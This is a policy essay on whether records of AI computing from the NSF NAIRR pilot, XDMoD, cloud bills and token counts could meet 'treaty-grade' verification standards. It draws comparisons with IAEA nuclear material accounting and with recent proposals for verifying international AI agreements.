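On a shared supercomputer, users submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides when and where each job runs. The XMS Team's *XDMoD Requirements Document* (2016) lists what a traditional job record contains: the user, the project, the submission, start and end times, the number of nodes and cores, and the charge. The 2016 format did not count GPUs. A record that does can show that a job ran on 64 GPUs for six days, but not how heavily it used them. If a job reserves four GPUs and uses only one, the centre normally charges for all four.

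The user's name can also be missing when a job comes through a science gateway, a website that runs jobs for a research community under one shared account. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) counted 35,185 people who ran jobs through 25 gateways between September 2022 and December 2023, three times as many as ran jobs directly. Thirteen of the gateways provided no information about their users, although ACCESS tells gateways to supply names separately (*Science Gateway Usage Reporting*).

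A cloud company usually sees which machines an account rents, but not the jobs run on them. It records the kind of machine, how long it was rented and the cost. A broker may receive only a summary of this record. For instance, Microsoft's *Get usage data for subscription by resource* describes a monthly total for each item a customer has set up. IBM also reports usage by month, with totals for a single item, a group of items or the whole account. The companies must meter in more detail than this to calculate their charges, but it is unclear how much of that detail CloudBank or the pilot gets.

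Even a detailed bill may not show which machines worked together. In 2016 the XMS Team found no consistent way to group related cloud machines into one job, so a training run on eight servers could look like eight separate rentals. The more detailed export in IBM's *Get account summary* includes each item's name and tags, which can help, but only if the team using the machines chose informative ones.

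Dedicated clusters have a similar problem. The XMS Team noted that some centres planned to report a reservation (a block of machines set aside for one project) as a single job, and that records of the work inside it would not always be available. If NVIDIA reported a donated cluster this way, an accurate entry might be "32 GPUs, one month", which would not show how many models the team trained, if any.

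An AI model company counts the tokens that customers send and receive. The text might reveal a project's purpose, but the count alone does not, since a climate study and an advertising campaign could use the same number of tokens. The count also doesn't show which chips ran the model or for how long.

| Record | Allocated | Billed | Computed | Computed for the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
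| Pilot's award listing | Yes | No | No | Gives the purpose, but no use |
| Scheduler log | No | Yes, as time on the machine | Upper limit, if the chip is known | No |
| Hardware performance data | No | No | Estimate | Sometimes a hint, from the program's name |
| Cloud bill | No | Yes, in dollars and often hours | Upper limit, if it lists the machine type and hours | No |
| Token count | No | Yes | Only with details of the model | No |
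| Final report | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, in the team's own words |

### How XDMoD works

NSF's programmes measure supercomputer use with XDMoD (XD Metrics on Demand). A team at the University at Buffalo runs the ACCESS version. According to White and colleagues, it combines allocation records, usage reports and scheduler logs from providers, logs from research clouds, and descriptions of each machine's hardware. Its data begin in January 2004.

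Users can chart totals by machine, field of science or allocation. They can also export raw fields listed in the ACCESS data catalogue, such as the start and end time of a single job. An analyst can therefore often examine individual jobs on public supercomputers as well as the totals.

XDMoD converts the use of different machines into a common unit, the ACCESS Credit Equivalent, which equals one hour on one processor core of the Expanse supercomputer. Each provider sets the exchange rate for its own machine and can vary it to manage demand, though White and colleagues used only the fixed base rates. A credit equivalent therefore partly reflects how providers choose to set their rates. It is useful for comparing how much of the national supply different groups consumed, but converting it into FLOP requires knowing which machine was used and the original hours.

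XDMoD's catalogue lists allocated and used credits separately, so the system tracks allocated and billed amounts well. Estimating what the chips computed requires performance data from the nodes, which not every machine has supplied.

White and colleagues ran into this gap when they studied why GPU use was growing. They tracked jobs written in Python, the usual language for AI work, but had GPU data for such jobs from only one machine, Pittsburgh's Bridges-2. Python jobs there were growing in size and number, while use of two molecular-simulation programs had barely changed, so they concluded that AI was the likely cause. That inference is reasonable for a trend, but Python use would be a poor way to classify a single job because scientists also use Python for plenty of work unrelated to AI.

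The totals also depend on how users get access. The Open Science Pool, a network that shares spare computing among institutions, supplies hundreds of millions of core-hours but reported only about 53,000 credit equivalents to ACCESS over 16 months. Researchers can sign up with the pool directly instead of going through ACCESS.

### Do donated resources report to XDMoD?

Many of the pilot's public machines do. Dean's *What is MMS Developing?* lists two of them, DeltaAI and Voyager, among the Buffalo team's new integrations.

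CloudBank also reports, but mainly on spending. Dean describes plans to add its allocations to XDMoD and to express its usage in credit equivalents. The conversion could be misleading, because a credit equivalent represents processor time, while a CloudBank dollar may have paid for storage. ACCESS notes that XDMoD currently has no data on which software CloudBank users run.

Usage records for some donated computing have probably reached XDMoD through CloudBank. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024) announced that CloudBank would manage the pilot's Amazon and Azure credits, and Weeden (2024) names CloudBank as a source of usage data in the paper *ACCESS Metrics*.

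There is little evidence about the machines that companies offer directly. Weeden also names the NAIRR pilot as a source but doesn't specify whether he means all of its resources or only the public ones. No public document appears to name DGX Cloud, Voltage Park or OpenAI as reporting to XDMoD.

Reporting would be technically easy for a company that runs a GPU cluster with a scheduler. In draft instructions from 2023, ACCESS asks operators of machines outside its own programme for daily scheduler logs, a list of users and a description of the hardware, and makes the data available to NSF staff. It lists project names and funding agencies only as "desirable". Operators can upload the logs as text files with a secret token, which identifies the sender but doesn't prove that the logs are complete. A company that sells access to models would need a different format, because it has no scheduler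 jobs to list.

Antypas says the pilot's back-end operations track "all contributed resources", so NSF probably gets some figures from every donor. Most likely, public machines supply job-level records, CloudBank supplies spending figures, and the other donors send summaries to the allocations team.

### Converting between units

One of the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop rate "excellent" is for 50,000 GPU-hours on Purdue's Anvil and 25,000 hours on Voyager's Gaudi chips, an AI processor made by Intel. The applicants wanted a recent GPU "like A100s or H100s", and Anvil has both. At 40 per cent of each chip's top speed, the GPU part of the request comes to:

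A100: 50,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

H100: 50,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The same number of hours can therefore mean more than three times as much computation. But the applicants found that their program ran only about twice as fast on H100s as on A100s. If it reached 40 per cent of top speed on an A100, it reached about 25 per cent on an H100. At that rate, 50,000 H100-hours would be about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

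The Gaudi hours involve another conversion. The applicants planned about 200 training runs. Earlier runs had taken roughly 500 hours each on an A100, so the total would be about 100,000 A100-hours. If the 50,000 GPU-hours were on A100s, they would cover half of this, and the 25,000 Gaudi-hours would have to cover the other half. The applicants seem to have counted one Gaudi-hour as two A100-hours, but the sample doesn't explain why.

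NSF's "A100 GPU hours equiv" has the same weakness, because the slides don't include a conversion rate. Voltage Park's one million H100-hours would be about 3.2 million A100-hours if converted by top speed, but only 2 million if converted by the speed-up these applicants measured.

Other units are easy to misread. Another sample request is for 18,000 node-hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. In a sample request for a class, 150 students each use a GPU for 20 hours, a total of 3,000 hours, which the machine's local accounting converts to 96,000 service units. If each student had only half an A100, the minimum in the request, the class would use 1,500 full A100-hours. The class also needs online notebooks from another provider, which allocates them by number of students.

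When usage is recorded in dollars, the price of a GPU-hour adds uncertainty about how much computing was done. The table shows what a $100,000 credit would buy at different prices if the team spent it all on H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of top speed. The middle price is roughly what NVIDIA's pledge implied for a donated GPU-hour.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
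| $4.10 | about 24,400 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| $8.00 | 12,500 | 1.8 × 10^22 |

A bill that lists the machine type and the hours avoids this problem, while a bare total in dollars could fit any row.

The sample request for GPT-4o gave the monthly cost as $1,335 instead of $1,375. The applicants carried the error into the yearly total, which they rounded to $16,000 when it should have been $16,500. The difference is only 3 per cent, and the team might never have noticed it. But Michael and Middelkoop presented this request as a model for others, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the figures are right.

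The number of tokens also cannot be calculated from the dollar amount. At the request's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, $1,375 could buy 275 million input tokens, about 92 million output tokens, or a mixture of the two.

Even exact token counts aren't enough to calculate the computation used without the model's size, which OpenAI hasn't published for GPT-4o. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters per token, the request's 125 million tokens a month would take about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 18 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of top speed. With 10 billion parameters, they would take under two hours.

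### What aggregation removes

Adding up usage records makes them easier to compare and protects users' privacy, but it also removes details needed to identify a large training run. The student's run used 64 GPUs for six and a half days, or about 10,000 GPU-hours. A team that kept 14 GPUs busy for a month would use about the same amount. Someone could tell the two cases apart from a scheduler log, but not from a monthly project total, which omits how many GPUs ran at the same time.

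Each further summary removes more detail. When the team's accounts are combined into one project total, the student's share is lost. If NSF then puts the project in a size bin, the exact total is lost too. A programme-wide total doesn't show how much any single project used. If ten projects used 100,000 GPU-hours between them, each may have used 10,000, or one may have used 91,000 and the others 1,000 each.

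Summarizing usage data loses no detail permanently if someone keeps the original records. XDMoD has job-level data for many public machines, so an analyst who doubts a total can often recalculate it. No public document requires a company that donates machines to keep its logs. If NVIDIA deleted its logs when the projects on its donated clusters ended, the pilot may have little left beyond the award sizes, any summaries NVIDIA sent and the researchers' own reports.

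## What treaty-grade accounting would require

States that agreed to limit AI computing would need records that could satisfy suspicious outsiders as well as paying customers. A company can bill correctly even if it deletes its logs when a project ends, but a foreign government that suspected the project of hiding a forbidden training run would then have little to examine.

No treaty limits AI computing today, so there is no official standard for the records such a treaty would need. "Treaty-grade accounting" here means records of computing that are complete, correct and independently checkable enough for a distrustful foreign state to rely on. Two bodies of work help make this definition more precise. International inspectors have checked states' accounts of nuclear material for more than sixty years, and since 2023 researchers have proposed ways to check agreements on AI.

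### How states account for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The terms of inspection come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a template for the agreement each country signs.

Nuclear material accounting happens at three levels. The operator of a nuclear plant measures its material and keeps records for at least five years. A national authority reports changes in the stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and check the plant's instruments.

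For this purpose, operators divide their sites into material balance areas. A material balance area is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out and take stock of what is inside. At the end of each period, the operator compares the stock that should be there with the stock it finds. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

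Some difference is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are never exact. Whether it is alarming depends partly on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) lists this as 8 kg for plutonium.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left but finds 117 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.5 per cent for this kind of plant, or 2 kg if applied to the 400 kg the plant received. Measurement error could easily explain a gap of 3 kg, but it would almost never explain one of 8 kg, four times the uncertainty.

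At a plant that receives 2,000 kg a year, however, the uncertainty would be 10 kg, so someone could take enough for a bomb without it showing in the yearly balance. The agency can respond with smaller balance areas, more frequent balances, or seals and cameras.

Inspectors also have to find a theft or diversion in time to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium oxide, and one to three months if the plutonium was still in used reactor fuel. If the fuel plant holds plutonium oxide, a yearly count would come much too late, so inspectors need other checks during the year.

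For decades, inspectors concentrated on the material that states declared. In the early 1990s, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite having an inspection agreement. This showed that a state's accounts could be accurate for all the material they listed but omit an entire plant. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an additional agreement, which countries can sign to give inspectors more information and access.

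The nuclear rules also let a country ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material, but the limit applies to the country as a whole. It is normally one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with less enriched uranium counting for less. A government therefore can't hide enough for a bomb by dividing it among many exempt laboratories. If an AI treaty exempted research computing, a similar national limit would restrict how much forbidden training a government could pass off as research.

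### Computing leaves nothing to weigh

The comparison with nuclear material fails at the closing stock, the amount left at the end of the accounting period. An inspector can still weigh plutonium in December if a plant received it in March and kept it, but a GPU-hour used in March is gone. The chips remain, but they look the same whether they trained a model, forecast the weather or sat idle. The trained model may still exist, but even one with a trillion parameters would fit on a portable drive, which is easy to hide.

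An inspector could instead count the chips and calculate how many hours they could have run. Imagine a treaty that bans any training run above 10^25 FLOP without approval, and a company with a data centre of 20,000 H100s. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a banned run would take about 7 million GPU-hours. In a 30-day month the data centre has 14.4 million hours available. If the company declares 11 million hours of use and the inspector can confirm 2.9 million hours of idle time, the balance is:

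14.4 million − 11.0 million − 2.9 million = 0.5 million hours unaccounted for

Those hours could provide about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 per cent of the limit. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so the same gap every month would add up to a banned run in about 14 months. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with material that disappears a little at a time, and one way to detect such losses is to add up the gaps over several periods.

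Idle time is the hardest part of this balance to check. In April, an inspector can't confirm that the chips were idle in March unless a meter she trusts was already running in March. She depends much more on measurements made at the time than a nuclear inspector does, who can weigh the material if he doubts the records.

Purpose is also harder to establish, since the total number of operations, like a bill, gives little indication of it. The limit would also go out of date because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics.

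### What researchers have proposed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early plan for checking large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) The plan has three parts:

1. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights for an inspector to retrieve later.
2. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights.
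3. Someone would monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

The snapshots partly make up for the missing closing stock because an inspector can examine them after the run. Shavit says the plan still requires researchers to solve a set of technical problems, including how a developer could prove that a particular run produced a particular model.

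*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers whether cloud companies, as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, could keep records, verify customers' identities, account for the computing each customer uses, and classify workloads by type. Cloud companies are an obvious choice because they already meter their customers. The paper also discusses how to regulate the cloud companies themselves. A treaty would have to do this, because a company might hide a banned run of its own or help a customer hide one.

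The most detailed of these proposals is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who adapted a framework from the IAEA and interviewed 18 experts. They would require major AI developers and cloud companies to declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A declaration of use would include the model's weights, the training code and data, and details of how heavily the work used the hardware. The inspector would then have to establish four things:

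- the declared work happened as described
- the work complied with the rules
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there were no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. They leave open who should do the checking. It could be a rival government or an international body.

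Companies would be very reluctant to give a foreign inspector their weights and code. Baker and colleagues suggest examining these in a small computing cluster that both sides help secure and that releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The nuclear system has a simpler version of this idea, in which a state can ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process so inspectors can check what goes in and out without studying the process itself.

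Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which could help with all four checks:

| Source | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing flawed chips is expensive |
| Taps on the network | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
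| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Imprecise, and high accuracy may take one sensor per chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Staff answers to agreed questions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states may be unable to confirm the findings |

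The three methods that rely on people could start soonest, because much of the equipment for the other three doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against determined attackers.

The physical sensors show how hard it is to measure computation from outside. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips can run at anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their top speed, and power use doesn't translate neatly into operations. One of their methods is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently and calculate how many hours it should have taken. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s and the inspector assumes 50 per cent efficiency:

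10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 556,000 GPU-hours

If the program reached only 35 per cent, the run took about 794,000 hours, and an honest developer would have to explain the other 238,000. If the inspector assumed 35 per cent instead, a developer who reached 50 per cent could hide the same number of hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers run their programs more efficiently, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

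Other recent work deals more with the politics. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an AI agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can verify it. According to IAPS, which contributed to that work, they made pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make their conclusions more robust. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the nuclear inspectors' methods could offer AI inspectors.

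*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. It bases its analysis on limits on training computation, which it treats as a proxy for a rule based on safety. Ideally, states might approve a system after seeing evidence that it is safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to make that rule workable. Even perfect computing records would therefore show only that a state had obeyed the computation limits, which are a rough substitute for the safety rule it wanted.

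Inspectors would need records of use if a treaty limited what people do with their AI chips. If it only limited how many chips each state could own, they would instead need declarations of ownership and a way to find hidden data centres, as Baker and colleagues point out.

### Six tests

The nuclear rules and the AI proposals suggest six tests for treaty-grade accounting. The examples below use the imaginary limit of 10^25 FLOP and the company with 20,000 H100s.

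The first test is completeness, meaning the accounts cover every relevant chip and all the work done on it. The company passes if inspectors can match its chip purchases to the chips in its buildings, and if declared use and confirmed idle time account for nearly all the available hours. A perfect report on the 20,000 chips would still fail if it left out 2,000 more in a warehouse, because those could finish a banned run in about five months. A treaty would probably excuse small owners from reporting, but because small violations can add up, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds for individual checks below the overall limit.

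Correctness means that each entry matches what happened, within a stated margin of error. The company passes if the inspector's own meters agree with its figures, and if re-running random parts of the declared work gives the same results. Re-running a small sample can be surprisingly powerful. If the company had invented 5 per cent of the steps in a run and the inspector repeated 100 random steps, the chance of hitting at least one invented step would be:

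1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 per cent

This assumes that the inspector can recognise an invented step, and Baker and colleagues warn that a skilled cheat might be able to fake convincing results. The company fails if its log records a month of answering customers' questions when the chips were training a model. It also fails if its margin of error is too wide, because figures accurate only to within 50 per cent could hide a banned run in a single month.

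**Attribution** means linking the computing to a real user and a purpose. An entry passes if it names the laboratory that controlled the work and identifies the code it ran, and the inspector can confirm both. An entry that reads "university account, 3 million hours, research" fails. A system also fails if a developer can split a banned run among ten accounts without anyone noticing that the accounts are connected.

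Inspectors would also have to check computing declared as non-AI work, since a company could label a training run as weather forecasting. Baker and colleagues note that if the work isn't sensitive, inspectors could use methods that don't protect secrets, such as reading the code directly. That should make open research easier to check than commercial work.

To be timely, records must reach the inspector soon enough for someone to stop a violation or respond before it does harm. The 20,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about 15 days, so daily figures would be frequent enough. The nuclear reporting schedule would be too slow, because a run that started on 1 March would finish around the middle of the month, but the report wouldn't be due until 30 April. With 100,000 chips, the run might take only three days.

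Inspectors also need the records to be kept long enough for a later investigation. Nuclear operators keep theirs for at least five years. Baker and colleagues consider keeping sensitive AI data for only a few days if inspectors find no discrepancies, mainly to protect privacy. They estimate that storing the text users exchange with a model adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running it, so cost is not the main obstacle.

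The fifth test is whether the checker is independent, with its own evidence and no stake in the result. Inspectors pass if they answer to all the treaty's parties and use equipment they have examined themselves. Only confirming that the totals in a company's logs add up isn't enough, because false figures can add up too. Even an honest national agency can't meet the test on its own, since a rival state would suspect it of protecting its own country's companies. The nuclear system uses national authorities' reports but also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency take independent measurements.

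The inspected state will also worry about spying. Under the IAEA template, it can object to a particular inspector and the agency must propose another. If repeated objections obstruct inspections, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can consider what to do.

Finally, the treaty must set a **consequence for discrepancies**. The system meets this requirement if the treaty gives the company a week to explain the missing 0.5 million hours, then allows a special inspection, and lets the other parties respond if the gap remains. It fails if someone records the gap but nobody acts on it, because a company that expects no response has little reason to keep accurate records.

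Under the nuclear rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report a state if inspectors can't verify that no material has gone to weapons. It doesn't have to prove that the state built a bomb, so losing records doesn't protect a state. The board must still give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, starting with requests for clarification and moving to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties.

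They also suggest a way to decide whether a cloud company or its customer is to blame for a violation. The company would have to report violations on its machines, and inspectors could treat a failure to report one as a sign that it was involved. This seems fair only if the company could have recognised the violation, which it often can't do from a bill.

No real system would pass all six tests perfectly. The nuclear system doesn't, as the 2,000 kg plant shows, but it can still deter a state that thinks inspectors might catch it. It would be reasonable to pass a system if its remaining gaps are too small, or too risky to exploit, for a violation that would matter to the other parties.

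### Bills, audits and grant reports

Treaty-grade accounting requires more than accurate billing. A bill only has to show what a customer owes, so a bill for a banned training run can be accurate. If a company uses its own chips for the run, there may be no bill at all.

Customers check their bills mainly to avoid paying too much. If the customer and the company both want to hide a computing run, neither will complain. Nuclear inspectors can compare two measurements of the same delivery. If one plant records sending 100 kg and another records receiving 95 kg, someone has to explain the missing 5 kg. With rented computing, both sides usually rely on the company's meter, so their figures will agree even if the meter is wrong.

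A financial audit is more independent, but auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. At $4 per GPU-hour, the banned run would cost about $28 million. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, that is less than 0.03 per cent of revenue, which an auditor would normally consider too small to matter. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement to other checks because a company could forge the documents, although forgery would be harder if its staff had a safe way to report it.

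Grant reports state what the computing was for, which bills and audits mostly leave out. But researchers write these reports themselves and have no reason to list everything else that ran on the machine. A report can fully satisfy the funder and still give a foreign inspector no way to check how much computing the project used.

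## Could split authority meet that standard?

If a treaty exempted research computing, foreign governments would need to know that the hours a company labelled as NAIRR research were really used for it. The NAIRR pilot's records would probably not be enough to establish this, because NSF did not design the pilot to satisfy a treaty. The important questions are how far short the records fall and whether dividing authority among NSF, a broker and the companies makes false records easier or harder to catch.

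### The six tests applied

On the public evidence, company-run NAIRR resources do not clearly pass any of the six tests.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Unmet | The pilot's records leave out everything else the companies' chips do |
| Correctness | Unknown | Companies have reasons to meter accurately, but nobody has published a check of their meters |
| Attribution | Partly met | Each award has a named researcher and an abstract, but nobody routinely confirms what code ran |
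| Timeliness | Unknown | Companies meter as they go, but how soon NSF gets the figures and how long companies keep them isn't public |
| Independence | Unmet | No foreign or international body takes its own measurements |
| Consequences | Unmet | A user can lose an account, but no public rule covers a gap in a company's own figures |

The pilot does best on attribution. Its website lists NAIRR researchers' names, project titles and abstracts, whereas ordinary cloud customers don't have to tell the public what they rent machines for.

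Some of these results could improve without any change in practice. If NSF published its agreements with donors, and they turned out to require companies to keep detailed logs for five years, the pilot would do much better on timeliness. Until then, a distrustful government would treat "unknown" as "unmet". The result for consequences is less likely to change. Even if a donor agreement included a strict penalty, only NSF could impose it, and a rival state would doubt that NSF would do so against an American company on the rival's behalf.

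### The case for split authority

Someone who thinks the pilot's arrangement could support a treaty might argue as follows:

1. Nuclear inspectors start from records that plant operators keep, so records kept by companies are not worthless.
2. Cloud companies meter use closely because they bill for it.
3. The provider, the broker and the programme hold separate records, which an inspector could compare.
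4. Dividing authority therefore makes a false record easier to detect.

The nuclear comparison shows only that a company's records are a usable starting point. Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's records by weighing the material, but they can't weigh a GPU-hour. An AI treaty would therefore need meters that inspectors trust, no matter who ran the machines.

The claim about billing is weaker when nobody pays. A team using a donated cluster has no bill to dispute, and a company training its own model has no customer to satisfy. Microsoft deducts donated credits from a normal Azure bill, though, so it presumably meters those users as carefully as paying ones. The claim therefore seems right for credits and for computing that CloudBank buys, doubtful for donated clusters, and wrong for the companies' own training runs, which would matter most for a treaty.

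The records are also less independent than they look, because CloudBank relies on the cloud companies' figures. However, the research team often has a record that doesn't depend on the company. Training programs usually keep timestamped logs of their progress, so if Microsoft reported 40,000 GPU-hours for a team whose logs covered 10,000, an inspector could ask about the rest. The team would have little reason to lie for Microsoft. Its logs would miss idle time and some failed runs, so this comparison could expose only large false entries.

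### The case against

The opposing argument has more premises, and some are stronger than others:

1. Some resource providers train or host the most advanced AI models on their own machines.
2. The pilot uses only a sliver of those machines.
3. Nothing public gives outsiders a right to inspect them.
4. Usage records mix units and lose detail as people summarise them.
5. Donors can withdraw.
6. A foreign state therefore can't rely on the pilot's records to show what the companies' chips did.

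No company publishes what share of its machines goes to the pilot, but the pledges indicate the scale. At $4 per GPU-hour, Microsoft's $20 million pledge would buy 5 million hours. The imaginary data centre with 20,000 H100s could supply that in about ten days, and the largest cloud companies have many times more chips.

A defender of the pilot could accept both points about the companies' machines but call them irrelevant. A treaty would make companies declare their large training runs separately, so the pilot's records wouldn't need to cover them. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. Microsoft's largest advertised NAIRR award would be enough to run only about 140 GPUs.

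This objection is right about the research projects themselves. But the company's other chips sit in the same kinds of buildings and run the same kinds of jobs, so an inspector who can't see them can't tell whether a declared research project was the only thing running. Once inspectors can check the whole data centre, the pilot's records add little to what they know.

NSF's inspector general has subpoena power, and the unpublished donor agreements may let NSF audit companies, but a foreign government can't use either power. In nuclear agreements, as Baker and colleagues note, inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. Nobody could presume the same of a company that turned away a foreign inspector today, because the company would break no known rule of the pilot.

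The complaint about mixed units is probably the easiest to answer, because NSF could ask for better records, but the unit still has to be chosen with care. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Under a limit on total FLOP, states would have to agree on whether the repeated calculations count. Chip-hours avoid some of this problem because they measure how long a chip is in use, whether or not it is repeating calculations.

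A treaty would need to require donors to keep records even after they withdraw, because inspectors may ask in December about computing provided in March. A defender of split authority might say that a donor who leaves has no more research computing to account for, but inspectors may still have questions about what it provided before leaving.

Both arguments can be right. Separate record-keepers can catch a liar if at least one of them is honest and has useful evidence, but they can't vouch for machines they never see. The value of splitting authority therefore depends on who is lying.

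### A user deceives everyone

Suppose a researcher wants to use the pilot for a training run above the hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent efficiency. Microsoft offered three awards of $3.5 million. Each would buy 875,000 hours at $4 an hour, so she would need eight awards of that size.

She could try to combine smaller awards from several companies. The NAIRR Pilot sets no fixed upper limit on requests and accepts projects that need several sites, such as those that train one model across machines in different places. Each company would see only its own part of the run, but the allocations team has the full list of awards and could notice the same people or similar abstracts on several of them.

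Split authority works fairly well here because the researcher controls neither the award list nor the companies' meters. The records are much better evidence of a run's maximum size than of its purpose, but an inspector wouldn't need to know the purpose to rule out a large run. If the records show that the researcher's team had 875,000 hours in total, the team can't have done a run that needs 7 million.

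She could still combine her award with computing bought elsewhere. The pilot would have no record of the purchase, so the inspector would need the seller's records too.

### A company deceives the programme

A company could train a forbidden model on its own machines and tell inspectors that the 7 million hours went to NAIRR research. If the pilot had awarded only 1 million hours on those machines, the inspectors could expose the lie by comparing the hours claimed with the hours awarded.

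A cleverer company would claim only the hours researchers left unused. If teams used 600,000 of the 1 million hours, it could hide 400,000 hours, or about 6 per cent of the forbidden run. The teams' own logs might expose some of that.

Dollar credits would leave much more room for deception. A $20 million pledge pays for 2.5 million GPU-hours at $8 each, or 10 million at $2. If a company charged researchers $8 but told inspectors it had charged $2, it could report 7.5 million hours of research that never happened, enough to hide the whole forbidden run. Inspectors could expose the lie by checking the researchers' bills, if they could get them.

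The company might also recruit a laboratory to claim the run as its own. That would be easiest in a Deep Partnership, where the company helps decide which project it works with. The laboratory's logs would not be an independent check, and the allocations team would have little besides a plausible proposal and the company's figures. So split authority helps against a company acting alone, but only if someone records the awards in hours and compares them with evidence from honest users.

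### The government and a company act together

Split authority helps least if the US government is part of the deception. NSF could approve a fictitious project, the company could run the forbidden model under that project's name, and the usage records would match the award. CloudBank and the operations centre depend on NSF funding, and the company operates under US law, so adding another American record-keeper would do little to reassure China.

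The pilot's openness gives outsiders a small chance of noticing a hidden run. A foreign government could look up the researcher and search for papers, and a project that used 7 million hours without publishing anything would seem odd. A professor named on the award might also reveal the run. But the US government could spread the hours over dozens of invented projects, or leave the run out of the pilot's records.

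This is why a nuclear inspector doesn't work for the state she inspects. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union also inspected each other directly under some arms agreements. In both cases, someone outside the suspected state's control takes a measurement. Splitting authority among organisations that all answer to one state can't replace that outside measurement.

### Better records

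The simplest fix is a shared format for usage records that gives chip-hours by type of chip. For the student's language model, an entry might read "64 A100s, 9 a.m. on 3 March to 9 p.m. on 9 March, 9,984 chip-hours", with a project number. An inspector could convert this into a maximum number of FLOP without knowing any prices. The entry would also show how many chips ran at once, which a monthly total leaves out.

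This would be easy for most cloud companies but awkward for companies that sell access to models. To convert tokens into chip-hours, OpenAI would have to reveal how much hardware it needs to process a given amount of text, which would be useful to its competitors. A sensible format might let model companies give that figure only to an auditor who must keep it confidential.

A common format doesn't make the figures true, so the records could also carry digital signatures. A computer calculates a signature from a record and a secret key, and if someone later alters the record, the signature no longer matches. The company's billing system could sign each entry, which would stop anyone from changing past figures undetected, but the company could still sign a false entry.

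Signatures from the chips themselves would be harder to fake. Baker and colleagues describe chips with "secure boot", which lets them run only approved system software. Such a chip could hold a key that its owner can't read or change, and the approved software could use it to sign a log of the chip's work. Numbering the entries would help show whether someone had deleted one.

The maker of the chip normally approves the software. For much of the pilot's computing, that is NVIDIA, an American company and a donor. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the approval to an inspector, but they expect current versions of these security features to be hackable. The UK AI Security Institute has already used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But everyone in that project wanted it to work, which made it a much easier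 setting than a treaty between rivals.

### Audit rights

NSF could also ask donors to accept audits. A clause in each agreement could let a named auditor compare the usage records with the company's meters, require the company to keep logs for five years, and continue to apply after the company withdraws. NSF wrote in its call for bids that it may separately support "an evaluation entity" to examine the whole NAIRR programme. That entity could perhaps do the audits, but the call gives it no power over companies, so the agreements would have to provide that power.

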